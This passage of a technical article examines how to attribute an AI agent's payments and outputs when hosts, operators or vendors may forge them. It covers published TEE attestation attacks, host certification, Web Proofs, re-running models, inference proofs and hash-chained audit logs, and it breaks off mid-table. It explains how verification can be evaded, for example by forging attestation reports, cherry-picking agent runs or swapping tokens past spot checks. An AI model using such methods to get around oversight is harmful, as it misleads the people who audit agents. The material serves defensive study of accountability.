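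Wang's design is weak for attribution because the software computes every agent's key from the owner's master secret and passphrase, and the same inputs always give the same key. Wang presents this as a way to recover a lost agent, but it implies that the owner could recompute the key on another machine and sign as the agent without going through any of the eight checks. This matters a good deal to anyone trying to establish whether the owner or the agent made a payment, though it may not matter to an owner who accepts liability for everything the agent signs.

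A person can limit an agent's spending without holding its key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes services such as Turnkey, which keep the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and enforce spending caps and permitted destinations when signing. The person who sets the limits may still be able to request signatures if the service accepts their login as well as the agent's.

Hu and Long's design most cleanly separates the power to terminate an agent from the power to act in its name. The owner names in advance who may terminate the agent, such as a group of descendants acting together, a court or a community vote. No administrator has a master key, and the agent's own keys stay sealed in a TEE. Descendants with the power to terminate the agent still could not amend the will, so if carrying it out began to cause harm in one respect, they would have to tolerate the harm or lose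 the agent.

It is harder to prevent impersonation by someone who can correct an agent than by someone who can only stop it, because whoever can change the agent's instructions can also tell it what to sign. A verifier can take this into account only if changes to the instructions are public.

An operator who can stop the agent can also cherry-pick its payments by pausing it before each one and letting through only those the operator likes. This is much harder if a shutdown is permanent or visible to others.

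Stopping also doesn't help an agent that someone else has already stopped. If X did suspend tee_hee_he, the obvious remedy was an appeal from the account holder, but no human could act as the account holder during the first week.

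## When the attestation can be forged or relayed

In the invoice example, the bank checks that AMD certified the key behind the attestation report, that the measurement is as expected, and that the report covers the agent's public key. All three checks can pass even when someone other than the agent is signing. Researchers demonstrated this on Intel's and AMD's hardware several times between October 2025 and November 2026, mostly by acting as the host.

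### Leaked keys, forged reports and relayed reports

An attestation report can be genuine even though the agent's key has leaked. The right program may have started on a real chip and generated its key properly before somebody read the key out of the protected memory. After that, the agent and the thief can both sign, and the bank can't tell their signatures apart. Signatures from before the leak remain good evidence only if the bank can find out when the leak happened, and reading memory may leave no trace.

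If a report is forged, the agent may never have run. The forger generates a key pair and presents a report that ties the public key to the agent's measurement, so every signature that follows is the forger's. A forger with a copy of a chip's attestation key, which the chip uses to sign reports, can write any report on any computer until verifiers stop accepting that chip, but one who can only get a chip to sign a false measurement has to control that particular machine.

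A bank that registered the agent's real key earlier has some protection, because the forger's key will be different. This doesn't help if the agent's key comes from a vault that releases it to any machine with an acceptable report. The forger could use a forged report to get the real key, and the bank would again be unable to tell which of the two had signed.

In a relay, both the report and the agent are genuine, but the agent is running somewhere else. An impostor between the bank and the agent shows the bank the agent's report and then carries on the conversation in the agent's place. If the bank attributes everything that arrives over the connection to the agent, that will include the impostor's messages. If it accepts only payment orders signed with the key in the report, the impostor can do much less, because it doesn't have that key. It could still hold back an order the agent signed.

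### Results published from October 2025 to November 2026

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's system rated as trusted and up to date. They needed physical access to a server and control of its operating system. In its statement on the work, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel names the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

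With an extracted key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report without running anything in a TEE. This broke the guarantees of every application that relied on Dstack, the Phala framework that had run tee_hee_he a year earlier. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which made an unprotected workload appear to be running on a confidential GPU. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. This attack leaks keys rather than forging an attestation, but it would still let a host sign as the agent.

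Neither company offered a fix. Intel replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. An update might not have been possible anyway, since Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild.

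The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) requires no physical access. It assumes an attacker who controls all of the host's software and can replace its firmware, and Shen and Qin note that AMD's own threat model allows for this. On EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP, they extracted the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys.

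Those keys also depend on the firmware version, so a chip with old, flawed firmware normally can't sign a report as if it were updated. But anyone who has the secret can compute the key for every version and sign a report that lists the newest one. If a Milan chip's secret has leaked, the bank's firmware check therefore can't show which version the chip is running.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step of the attack as a legacy problem that the company mitigated in 2021 and that does not affect modern firmware. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply that the extraction itself requires no action because it depends on that first step. This isn't a good answer if the host is the suspect. A host can choose to run old firmware, and the attestation report was supposed to guard against that by revealing the old version.

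In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described a study of attested TLS, a protocol that assures a client that its encrypted connection ends inside a genuine TEE. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. None prevented relays, so an attacker could redirect the client to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and one of the flaws is rated high severity. In response, an IETF working group is adding formal verification to its standards.

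It is not entirely clear what an attacker needs to relay an attestation. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) distinguishes two attacks. In a diversion, the client reaches a genuine copy of the program on a machine it did not intend to use, which is harmless unless somebody can attack that machine. In a relay, the attacker reuses the real server's attestation report in a connection of their own. Sakurai argues that if the report covers the server's certificate, and not just a one-time number, a relay works only after a private key has leaked. If so, Contrast, which puts its connection key in the report, should be safe from relays until such a leak.

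*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that needs only one short period of physical access to the server, then runs entirely through software that the host controls. It affects Intel's TDX, the server version of Intel's SGX, and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with current DDR5 memory. These chips encrypt memory but cannot check that its contents are up to date.

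Two of the researchers' results on TDX matter for attribution. They switched someone else's confidential virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored everything, so that its attestation status looked normal throughout. They also started their own virtual machine and had the chip sign a report with a trusted program's measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the debugging result holds only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also works in the stricter optional mode, so a customer who pays for stronger memory protection may be safer from theft but is still exposed to forged reports.

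De Meulemeester and colleagues informed Intel and AMD before publication. AMD had already declined to fix an earlier physical attack by some of the same researchers, which it places outside its threat model in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Firmware changes might make particular attacks harder, but the missing check on memory probably won't be added until there are new processors.

Mior, made public in November 2026, is again a software attack. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker must control the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, and the BIOS, which starts the server. The server must also contain a suitable add-on device. The ETH Zurich team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

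The team could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. AMD lists corrected security firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers get the platform firmware from those makers, so in early December many servers probably still lacked the full fix.

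Before Mior, *RMPocalypse* forged attestation values in October 2025. Fabricked followed in April 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, let a malicious cloud host forge reports through software alone. All three attacks interfere with SEV-SNP while it starts up. AMD fixed Fabricked, but Mior uses a separate flaw, so a verifier should be cautious about assuming that the latest update prevents forgery.

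Some software attacks only leak secrets. Skyfall, disclosed in the same week as Mior, requires the attacker to control the hypervisor. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, which they had modified to make the key easier to catch. AMD's microcode fix also dates from 12 August, and platform firmware is planned for November.

An update doesn't repair evidence that a verifier has already collected. Any attestation report the bank stored in June 2026 came from a chip without the August fix, so the bank cannot rule out that someone forged it using a method that was not yet public.

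### Physical attacks and the makers' threat models

Intel and AMD sell protection from the cloud provider that doesn't cover people who can touch the machine, even though the provider owns or rents the building its servers are in. Part of the reason is technical. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger memory protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, far less than servers need. To reach a terabyte, Intel dropped the checks that would detect altered or outdated memory and switched to a form of encryption that reveals when the same data is written to the same memory location more than once. Intel and AMD leave it to the data center's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware.

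This is reasonable for the attackers most cloud customers worry about, such as an intruder who has taken over the provider's system software or another customer on the same machine, but much less so when the provider is the suspect. The poster that accompanies *TEE.fail* includes the warning that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." AMD's design treats the provider's software as hostile but relies on the provider's technicians to be honest, though they work for the same company as the administrators. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get the one visit that DDRop requires. A provider that wanted to impersonate a customer's agent could send someone to the rack.

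Chip makers undertake to prevent software attacks. The Mior paper points out that AMD explicitly distrusts the BIOS, so AMD's protections are supposed to hold even when an attacker modifies it. AMD issued firmware for Mior but declined to act on TEE.fail. Software attacks also add suspects, because an intruder can carry them out from another country. The table applies the published access requirements to an agent on a particular server.

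| Attack | The server's owner | A remote intruder who controls the server's software and firmware | An operator renting a virtual machine on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Yes | No | No |
| AMD key extraction | Yes, on EPYC Milan | Yes, on EPYC Milan | No |
| DDRop | Yes | Only if somebody has prepared the machine | No |
| Mior | Yes | Yes, if the server has a suitable device | No |

An operator that runs its agent on its own server belongs in the first column. This weakens the case of developers who offer an attestation report as proof that they can't interfere with their own agent, because the report is weakest as evidence against whoever has the machine. A developer who rents a virtual machine from an unconnected provider can make the same claim more credibly, but followers then need evidence that the machine belongs to that provider.

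### Certifying who manages a machine

Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, projects that use TEEs began to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Some accept only specific processors they know are in secure locations.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a general way to check that an attestation report came from a server that a particular organisation installed. Every major TEE has an identifier unique to the processor. When the organisation installs a server, it signs a certificate containing this identifier. A verifier checks the attestation report in the normal way, then compares the identifier in the report, or in the chip maker's certificate, with the one in the organisation's certificate.

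Suppose a forger extracts the attestation key from a server in their home and claims that the invoice agent is running at a well-known cloud provider. The chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the home server's identifier. The provider never issued a certificate for that identifier, so the bank rejects the report. The provider can also withdraw a server's certificate when it sells the server or discovers an attack, without waiting for Intel or AMD to act.

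In Sakurai's tests, the check added only about 5.2 milliseconds to verification on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. That was 36% of the normal verification time on TDX but 4.5% on SGX, where the test used a slow remote verification service. An alternative ties the report to a TPM in the server, and the TPM's part takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures Sakurai cites.

Intel and AMD have similar schemes. Intel proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements as a countermeasure to physical attacks. Under this scheme, a machine's owner signs a certificate over the machine's identifier. Any organisation should be able to use it, but it covers only Intel's TEEs. AMD's scheme replaces the chip's own key with one that AMD certifies for a particular cloud provider. These provider-specific keys already sign the reports of shared machines at AWS, and AMD appears to intend them only for cloud providers. They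 may not add much protection if a chip's secret has leaked because, as Shen and Qin explain, the provider's key reaches the machine through a channel that the chip's own key protects.

All of these schemes certify which organisation manages a machine, and none shows that the organisation left the machine alone. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the certifying organisation's servers, whether through mismanagement or through tampering in the supply chain, and makes the organisation responsible for its own security. In a dispute with the cloud provider, this leads to a circle:

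1. The bank suspects that the provider forged the invoice agent's attestation report, and with it the agent's signature.
2. The provider answers that forging a report takes physical access to the server.
3. To show that no attacker had such access, it presents a certificate that the server is in its own data center.
4. The certificate is good evidence of security only if the provider did not attack the server, which is what the bank wanted to find out.

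If the suspect is the provider, the certificate counts slightly against it, because it confirms that the provider had the machine. The certificate is much more useful if the suspect is the operator. An operator that rents a virtual machine can't walk into the data center, so a valid certificate largely rules out a physical attack by the operator acting alone. The bank can then focus on the provider, on intruders, and on what the operator could do through the agent's instructions.

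TEE Anchor also addresses only physical attacks. If an intruder uses Mior on a certified server, the forged report will have the right identifier and pass the extra check. Sakurai's analysis of relays excludes software flaws on the grounds that attestation will reveal firmware with a known flaw, and that if the flaw is unknown, the TEE has failed anyway. On EPYC Milan, attestation can't be relied on to reveal flawed firmware, because whoever extracts the chip's secret can choose which version the report shows.

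Having someone other than the provider vouch for the machine partly solves this circularity. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, as Sakurai describes it, is a group of independent organisations that jointly keep a signed list of processors and their physical locations. Members may have to witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident beacons, and a new entry requires a majority vote. Sakurai considers this costly, and it is, but it provides a safeguard that TEE Anchor lacks, because a provider cannot add a machine to the list on its own word. The provider's staff can still physically reach the machine after the witnesses leave. Knowing where a server is reveals little about what they do there, although a tamper-evident device may show that someone has moved or opened the machine.

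### Neutral hosts

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) suggests choosing a neutral third party with no incentive to cheat as the host. In its design, a TEE inspects a developer's secret source code and certifies the results for outsiders. The design distrusts everyone outside the TEE, so in theory it doesn't matter who owns the machine, but Imamura accepts that TEE.fail weakens this protection. A developer who hosted the inspection could forge a favorable certificate, and a dishonest host could steal the code.

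Imamura considers cloud providers natural candidates because they guard their data centers closely and often keep the locations secret. The choice fits many disputes about agents. If the invoice company and its bank disagree about who signed a payment, a large provider that rents out the server for a small fee has little to gain from forging the signature and could lose a good deal of business if anyone found out.

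The same provider may not be neutral in the next dispute. The agent might have agreed to a more expensive contract with the provider itself. The provider might also have supplied the model, and could then prefer a finding that an intruder signed over one that its model made a costly mistake. When one company is developer, operator and host, no party is neutral, and moving the agent to another company's servers would be a real improvement.

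A neutral host can still employ a dishonest technician, receive a court order or fail to notice an intruder in its software. The bank has to consider these possibilities even if it is sure the hosting company as a whole had no motive.

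## Proving that an output came from the declared agent

A bank that relies on an attestation report is trusting one machine, and anyone who can access it, for everything the agent signs there. Another approach is to publish a description of the agent and require evidence that the described agent produced each important output, so that a stolen key alone is not enough to forge one.

Grigor and colleagues developed this approach, called VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), in December 2025. They treat the host as the main adversary, able to swap the model, tamper with inputs, and invent or suppress outputs. They assume it cannot break standard cryptography or corrupt the outside services the agent uses, including the model vendor. They mainly consider agents that call a vendor's model over the internet while the host runs only the orchestration code.

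### Traces and identity documents

An *execution trace* is a step-by-step record of one run. At step j, the agent's core (its language model) returns some text, yⱼ, and may ask for tools. For each request, the trace lists the tool t, the input x that the core sent to it, and the result r that came back:

τ = ((y₀, T₀), (y₁, T₁), …, (yₙ, Tₙ)), where each Tⱼ is a set of triples (t, x, r)

Suppose the invoice agent looks up a supplier and then orders a payment. T₀ contains the supplier database, the supplier's name and the record that came back. T₁ contains the payment service, the amount and account number, and the confirmation. The trace is valid if the declared core produced each text and request from the transcript so far, and the declared tools returned the results. An output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as text from the core or as an input to a tool, such as the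 payment order.

The *Agent Identity Document* (AID) is the published description. It has an entry for the core and one for each tool, and each entry pairs a description with what a verifier needs to check that component's proofs, written V here:

AID = ((core, V_core), {(t, V_t) for each tool t})

An entry might list the model GPT-4o, the address where OpenAI serves it, and the public key of a certifying third party. The agent's identity is the hash of the whole document, ID = H(AID), so changing the model, a tool or the certifying party creates a new agent.

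The proof identifies a configuration, not a particular running copy. An output is authentic if any run of the declared agent produced it, so a stranger who copies a public AID and pays for their own model account could presumably produce authentic outputs too. The proof shows what decided on the order, but the bank still needs the agent's key or account to tell the company's invoice agent from a stranger's copy. The signature narrows down who submitted the order.

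A scheme for such proofs has two algorithms. Prove takes an output m and a trace and returns a proof π, and Verify accepts or rejects. Grigor and colleagues require two properties:

- *Completeness*: honest proofs always pass. For every authentic m with a valid trace τ, Pr[Verify(m, Prove(m, τ)) = 1] = 1.
- *Soundness*: forged proofs almost never pass. For any host with realistic computing power, Pr[m is not authentic and Verify(m, π) = 1] ≤ negl(λ).

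Here λ is the security parameter, which works roughly like a key length, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ.

An agent doesn't need a single proof that covers everything it did. The host can collect a separate proof for each model call and each tool call, and the verifier checks them all and then checks that they fit together. The supplier record from step 0, for instance, has to reappear in the transcript that the core received in step 1. The paper's composition theorem states that if each component's proofs are complete and sound against some class of attackers, the combination is complete and sound against

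Adv_agent = Adv_core ∩ Adv_t₁ ∩ Adv_t₂ ∩ …

If the transcript is consistent and the verifier accepts a false output, somebody must have forged at least one component's proof, which soundness makes very unlikely. Because a run has a limited number of steps, the total chance of forgery is still negligible.

An agent is protected only against attackers that all of its components can withstand. If the model's proofs hold up against the server's owner but the price feed's proofs depend on a TEE that the owner can break into, the agent as a whole is not protected against the owner.

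### How a Web Proof works

The core is the hardest component to cover, because model vendors don't normally supply proofs with their replies. A recording of the encrypted connection doesn't prove that the vendor sent a reply, because TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, gives the client and the server shared secret keys for the session. A host could therefore encrypt a reply of its own and claim that the vendor sent it.

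A *Web Proof* closes this gap by giving part of the client's role to a third party, called a notary. Grigor and colleagues use an existing system, TLSNotary:

1. The host opens a connection to the vendor's server together with the notary. The two run a protocol that lets them act as one client without showing each other their secrets. The vendor doesn't have to change anything.
2. The host sends the agent's request and receives the reply. Neither the host nor the notary can complete the session alone, and only the host can read the text.
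3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which is a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them.
4. The host shows the verifier the parts of the transcript it wants to disclose. It will usually hide its password for the vendor's service.
5. The verifier checks the notary's signature and the server's identity, and then compares the exchange with the AID. The AID contains hashes of two small programs, one that turns the agent's transcript into a web request and one that extracts text and tool requests from the reply. If the disputed output is among what the second program extracts, the verifier accepts it.

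The host may also want to hide its prompts, which is a bigger problem for attribution. The hidden text could contain an extra instruction to favor some supplier, and the verifier can't rule this out without a further proof that the text matches what the AID declares.

The verifier also has to trust the notary, because a notary that colludes with the host can certify a conversation that never took place. Grigor and colleagues argue that this requires less trust than TEE hardware does, since an independent organisation can act as notary, or several can share the role. This is a good argument if the notary has no connection to the operator. If the operator runs the notary, a Web Proof is about as trustworthy as the operator's own claim, so a verifier should check whose key the AID lists.

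### One decision by VeriTrade

VeriTrade is a trading agent that Grigor and colleagues built to try this out. It collects prices from CoinGecko and signs of market sentiment from the prediction market Polymarket, asks Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 what to do, and trades on a cryptocurrency exchange, CoW Swap. Suppose it decides to sell some Ether:

1. The requests for market data go through a *TEE proxy*, a relay program in a TEE that forwards each request and certifies the exchange. The proxy sees everything in readable form, which is harmless here because the data is public.
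2. The host adds the data to the transcript and sends it to Anthropic over a connection shared with a notary. A proxy would also have worked for this call, but it would have seen the agent's password and possibly its private prompts.
3. The model replies with an order to sell, and the notary signs its commitment.
4. The host submits the trade, along with the trace and its proofs.
5. An auditor checks the proxy's signatures on the market data and the notary's signature on the conversation with Anthropic. The auditor then confirms that the prices in the request are the ones the proxy certified, and finds the sell order in the reply.

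Over 20 runs, an authenticated decision took an average of 5.80 seconds with a Web Proof for the model call and 4.20 seconds with a TEE proxy. The difference hardly matters to an agent that trades periodically.

If the checks pass, the auditor knows that Anthropic's server answered this request with this order. The market data is less certain because VeriTrade's proxy relies on Intel's TDX, and after the attacks of the past year, whoever owns the proxy's server might be able to forge the prices.

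The proofs also don't stop a host that can use the agent's wallet from selling without running the model. An auditor would find a trade without a valid trace and could decline to attribute it to the agent. To prevent such a trade, the exchange or the wallet would have to reject orders that lack a proof.

A trace can also help when an agent has been deceived. If a tool's reply contained planted instructions, the trace shows which service delivered them, provided the host disclosed that part of the trace.

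### What Web Proofs and proxies cost

Grigor and colleagues ran their benchmarks on Google Cloud machines with four virtual processors. Each message had a 500-byte request and a one-kilobyte reply. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
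| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

TEE proxies added roughly 1–20% to response time. Web Proofs added about 15–80% to the first message, and by the 32nd, a message took about two to eight times as long as a direct call. The delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation, all of which must pass through the joint protocol. By the 32nd message, the delay was between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds whichever model answered, so the fastest models had the largest proportional slowdown.

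The paper describes the slowdown as typically under three times. That is fair for a whole session with Claude Haiku, where 32 messages took 136 seconds and would have taken about 58 at the speed of direct calls. By the 32nd message, however, the slowdown was above three times for four of the five models. The direct calls were all short, and one with a long transcript would probably also be slower, in which case the ratios overstate the slowdown somewhat.

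Much of the speed comes from opening a new connection for each message and preparing the next connections while the model is still answering. With one long connection, setup took about 9.8 seconds for six messages, the most it could handle, while the new design needs about 1.5 seconds. Running the notary inside a TEE, as extra protection against a dishonest notary, made a 32-message session 12% slower.

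Capacity may be a bigger obstacle than speed. The public notary in the tests accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per connection. At the message sizes used here, a conversation exceeds that limit by its fourth message, so the researchers had to run their own notaries for the long sessions. An operator with a long-running agent would need to find an independent notary with much higher limits.

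### Re-running the model

A verifier who has the model can run it again on the same input and compare the results, but they may differ even when the model is the same. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and the results vary even without that randomness. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input, with random choice turned off, gave 80 different outputs.

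Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for such differences. The provider and the verifier use the same seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. For each possible token i, the verifier computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature (which sets how much chance matters) and gᵢ is random noise that the seed determines. The token with the highest z is the one the model should have chosen. The verifier then measures how far the provider's token falls short:

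δ = z(expected token) − z(provider's token)

With an honest provider, δ was zero for more than 98% of tokens. Using 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Checking also takes less computation than generating, because the verifier can process a finished text in one pass.

This method works best against a provider that habitually runs the wrong model, but a dispute about an agent may depend on a single word. Suppose "reject" scores 7.3 and "approve" 7.2, and the host reports "approve". Rounding might explain the 0.1 gap. The substitution would stand out if "approve" had scored 2, but a host can choose to interfere only when the scores are close. Karvonen and colleagues note that single tokens typically carry too little information for a reliable verdict, so they average over many.

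Some other methods compare a fingerprint of the model's internal activity instead of its choice of tokens. They are weaker evidence that the model wrote the text, because a host can write the text itself, run the declared model over it and submit a genuine fingerprint.

Zhou proposes re-running specifically for agents, and measured how repeatable nine models from seven providers are at temperature zero. The score is the share of characters that match, position by position, between two runs on the same prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169, while outputs from different models matched at 0.114 on average. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence against a host that claims to run Haiku, but very weak evidence against one that claims to run Kimi.

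Zhou also calculates what a series of passed checks is worth. If a model passes n independent checks, then with confidence 1 − α it would fail on at most a share

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

of similar prompts. Fifty passes give a bound of 8.9% at 99% confidence. But this assumes that the same model answers the audit and the real requests. A host that switches models for one payment could pass every audit.

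Re-running also needs a trustworthy record of the input, since a false prompt can lead the right model to the wrong answer. Zhou's design has the sender sign each input so that the receiving agent can't alter it later. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have its weights, full context and seed, so a bank that wants to check a reply would have to ask the vendor.

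### Zero-knowledge proofs of the model's computation

Whoever runs a model could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that particular weights produced a reply, without revealing those weights. The difficulty has been the time this takes. In March 2026 Zhou put it at about 120 seconds for one complete pass through a model with 7 billion parameters, and attributed the figure to an identity system called BAID.

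*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on BAID, reports proof times on an Apple M1 computer. BAID took 15 seconds to prove that the operator's face matched a stored template, 31 seconds to prove that the agent's configuration matched its registered one, and 38 to 40 seconds to prove each turn of the agent's work. Those proofs cover the program around the model. For the model's replies, BAID relies on a method related to Web Proofs and does not prove the model's own computation. The 120 seconds is thus a rough estimate for a proof that BAID doesn't produce, and it may have been optimistic for older proof systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one inference by a model of that size.

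Zhou's proof takes 0.17 seconds for a short output, but it shows only that two texts are similar enough. The verifier still has to trust whoever re-ran the model to produce the second text.

The cost of these proofs has since fallen a lot, and they now work for large language models. When VET appeared, Grigor and colleagues could reasonably say that they worked only for small and medium-sized networks. In November 2026, Solberg presented *Sable*, which proves a 4,096-token sequence through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6 cents. The proof is large, at 135 megabytes, and does not keep the weights secret, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. In the same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced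 FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one processor for a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text as input.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses one proof to cover an agent's complete transcript, including authenticated tool results. Proving a real coding assistant's run took about 100 seconds, and checking the proof takes 0.28 seconds.

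Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because rounding would make an exact proof impossible. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. If the vendor serves the original but proves the whole-number version, the two may produce different words at the point in dispute. FlashProve's default setting checks only one token per proof, and a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one. For example, someone could cut "Pay the invoice, provided the manager confirms it" to "Pay the invoice".

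Song avoids the whole-number substitute by spot-checking the computation that the vendor actually ran. But at the default settings, a vendor could replace just under half the tokens in every reply without ever failing a check. Song mainly aims to catch vendors that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly leaves small changes to the output out of scope. Changing one account number in a payment order would therefore probably go undetected.

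A vendor's proof can reveal that the vendor substituted another model, while a Web Proof can reveal that the host misreported what the vendor sent. An AID can list either kind of proof, but the host can't prove a closed model's computation, so the vendor would have to.

The table compares the main options. The overheads for proxies and Web Proofs come from the VET benchmarks, and those for local TEEs and repeated execution are estimates by Grigor and colleagues. The last row uses the systems from November 2026.

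| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Proof | The notary and the outside service | 15–80% more at first, 2–8 times by message 32 | Private calls to outside services |
| TEE proxy | The chip, the proxy's program and the outside service | 1–20% more | Public data from outside services |
| Local TEE | The chip and the program in it | Up to 30% more | Models and tools on the host's own machine |
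| Repeated execution by a committee | An honest majority of members | A full run for each member | Small programs that always give the same result |
| Re-running only after a challenge | At least one honest challenger, besides the majority | Almost nothing extra without a dispute | Programs that always give the same result |
| Proof of the model's computation | The cryptography and the published commitment to the weights | Roughly 40–90 times the ordinary computation | High-value decisions, if the vendor cooperates |

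### Authentic outputs and host-independent autonomy

Grigor and colleagues reserve the term *host-independent autonomy* for a stronger property than VET achieves. It requires that a verifier can authenticate every output it sees and that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means such as timing or suppression.

Even authentication depends on outside services behaving correctly. If Anthropic's server returned a sell order that Claude Haiku never generated, VeriTrade's proofs would still pass. VET's guarantees also don't cover collusion between the host and a service, which is a serious gap when one company is both host and model vendor. And if a notary's signing key leaks, whoever has it can certify invented conversations.

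VET also doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent. A host could save Monday's order to sell and present it on Friday, when the agent would have bought. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic timestamps, or random numbers that a public source publishes at known times.

The host sees each output before anyone else and can exploit this without forging anything. A host that sees its agent about to make a large purchase could buy first for itself, then release the agent's order. The order is authentic and unaltered, but the agent's owner pays a higher price.

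Cherry-picking is the hardest problem for attribution. If an agent approves a payment in one run out of twenty, a host that runs it fifty times will very probably get an approval, complete with a valid proof. At VeriTrade's speed, fifty runs take less than five minutes. Saying that the agent approved the payment would be true but misleading, because the host effectively made the choice.

The more consistent the agent is, the less power this gives the host. If the agent approved such a payment only once in 10,000 runs, fifty attempts would succeed about 0.5% of the time. The host also gains less if somebody else fixes the random choices in advance. Solberg's proofs cover sampling from a seed that depends on a random number from the client, so repeating the same request with the same seed gives the same answer. The host could still reword the request, wait for new market data, or withhold an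 answer it didn't like.

A verifier who sees one approval can't tell whether the agent refused forty-nine times before it. The model vendor might be able to tell from its logs. Without the vendor's help, the verifier needs a record of the agent's runs that lets them detect missing entries.

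## Audit trails when the host keeps the logs

An audit trail is a record of actions that lets others establish later what happened. For most hosted agents, the orchestration code writes this record, usually to the host's own disk, where whoever administers the machine can delete, change or add entries. For example, a host could run an invoice agent fifty times, pass on the only approval, and delete the entries for the other forty-nine runs.

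### Four ways a log can be wrong

Vendors tend to describe a log as tamper-proof, as if that settled whether to believe it. Suppose the invoice agent's log for Tuesday includes a payment of $945 to a supplier. To rely on that log, a verifier needs four things to be true:

- The entries are unaltered. This fails if the host changed the amount on Wednesday.
- No entry is missing. This fails if the agent refused the same payment an hour earlier and the host deleted the refusal, or never recorded it.
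- Each entry was true when written. This fails if the logging software recorded an approval that the agent never gave.
- Each entry names the right actor. This fails if the payment went out exactly as recorded, but the finance manager made it with the agent's token.

Cryptography can show that nobody has altered or removed an entry since a particular moment. The entry's accuracy, including whether it names the right actor, depends on the software that wrote it and what that software could observe.

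### A hash chain with three entries

The usual protection against later edits is a hash chain, in which each entry depends on everything before it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, by Mamadou Keita and Christopher Homan of the Rochester Institute of Technology, uses the standard construction:

ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁)

Here eⱼ is the entry at position j, ℓⱼ is its link, and ℓⱼ₋₁ is the link of the entry before.

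A toy hash shows how this works. It multiplies the previous link by 3, adds the payment amount, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from a link of 10, and the agent makes three payments. Later the host changes the logged amount of the second payment from $945 to $915.

| Entry | Payment | Link as first written | Link recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 3 × 10 + 120 = 150, so 50 | 50 |
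| 2 | $945, changed to $915 | 3 × 50 + 945 = 1,095, so 95 | 3 × 50 + 915 = 1,065, so 65 |
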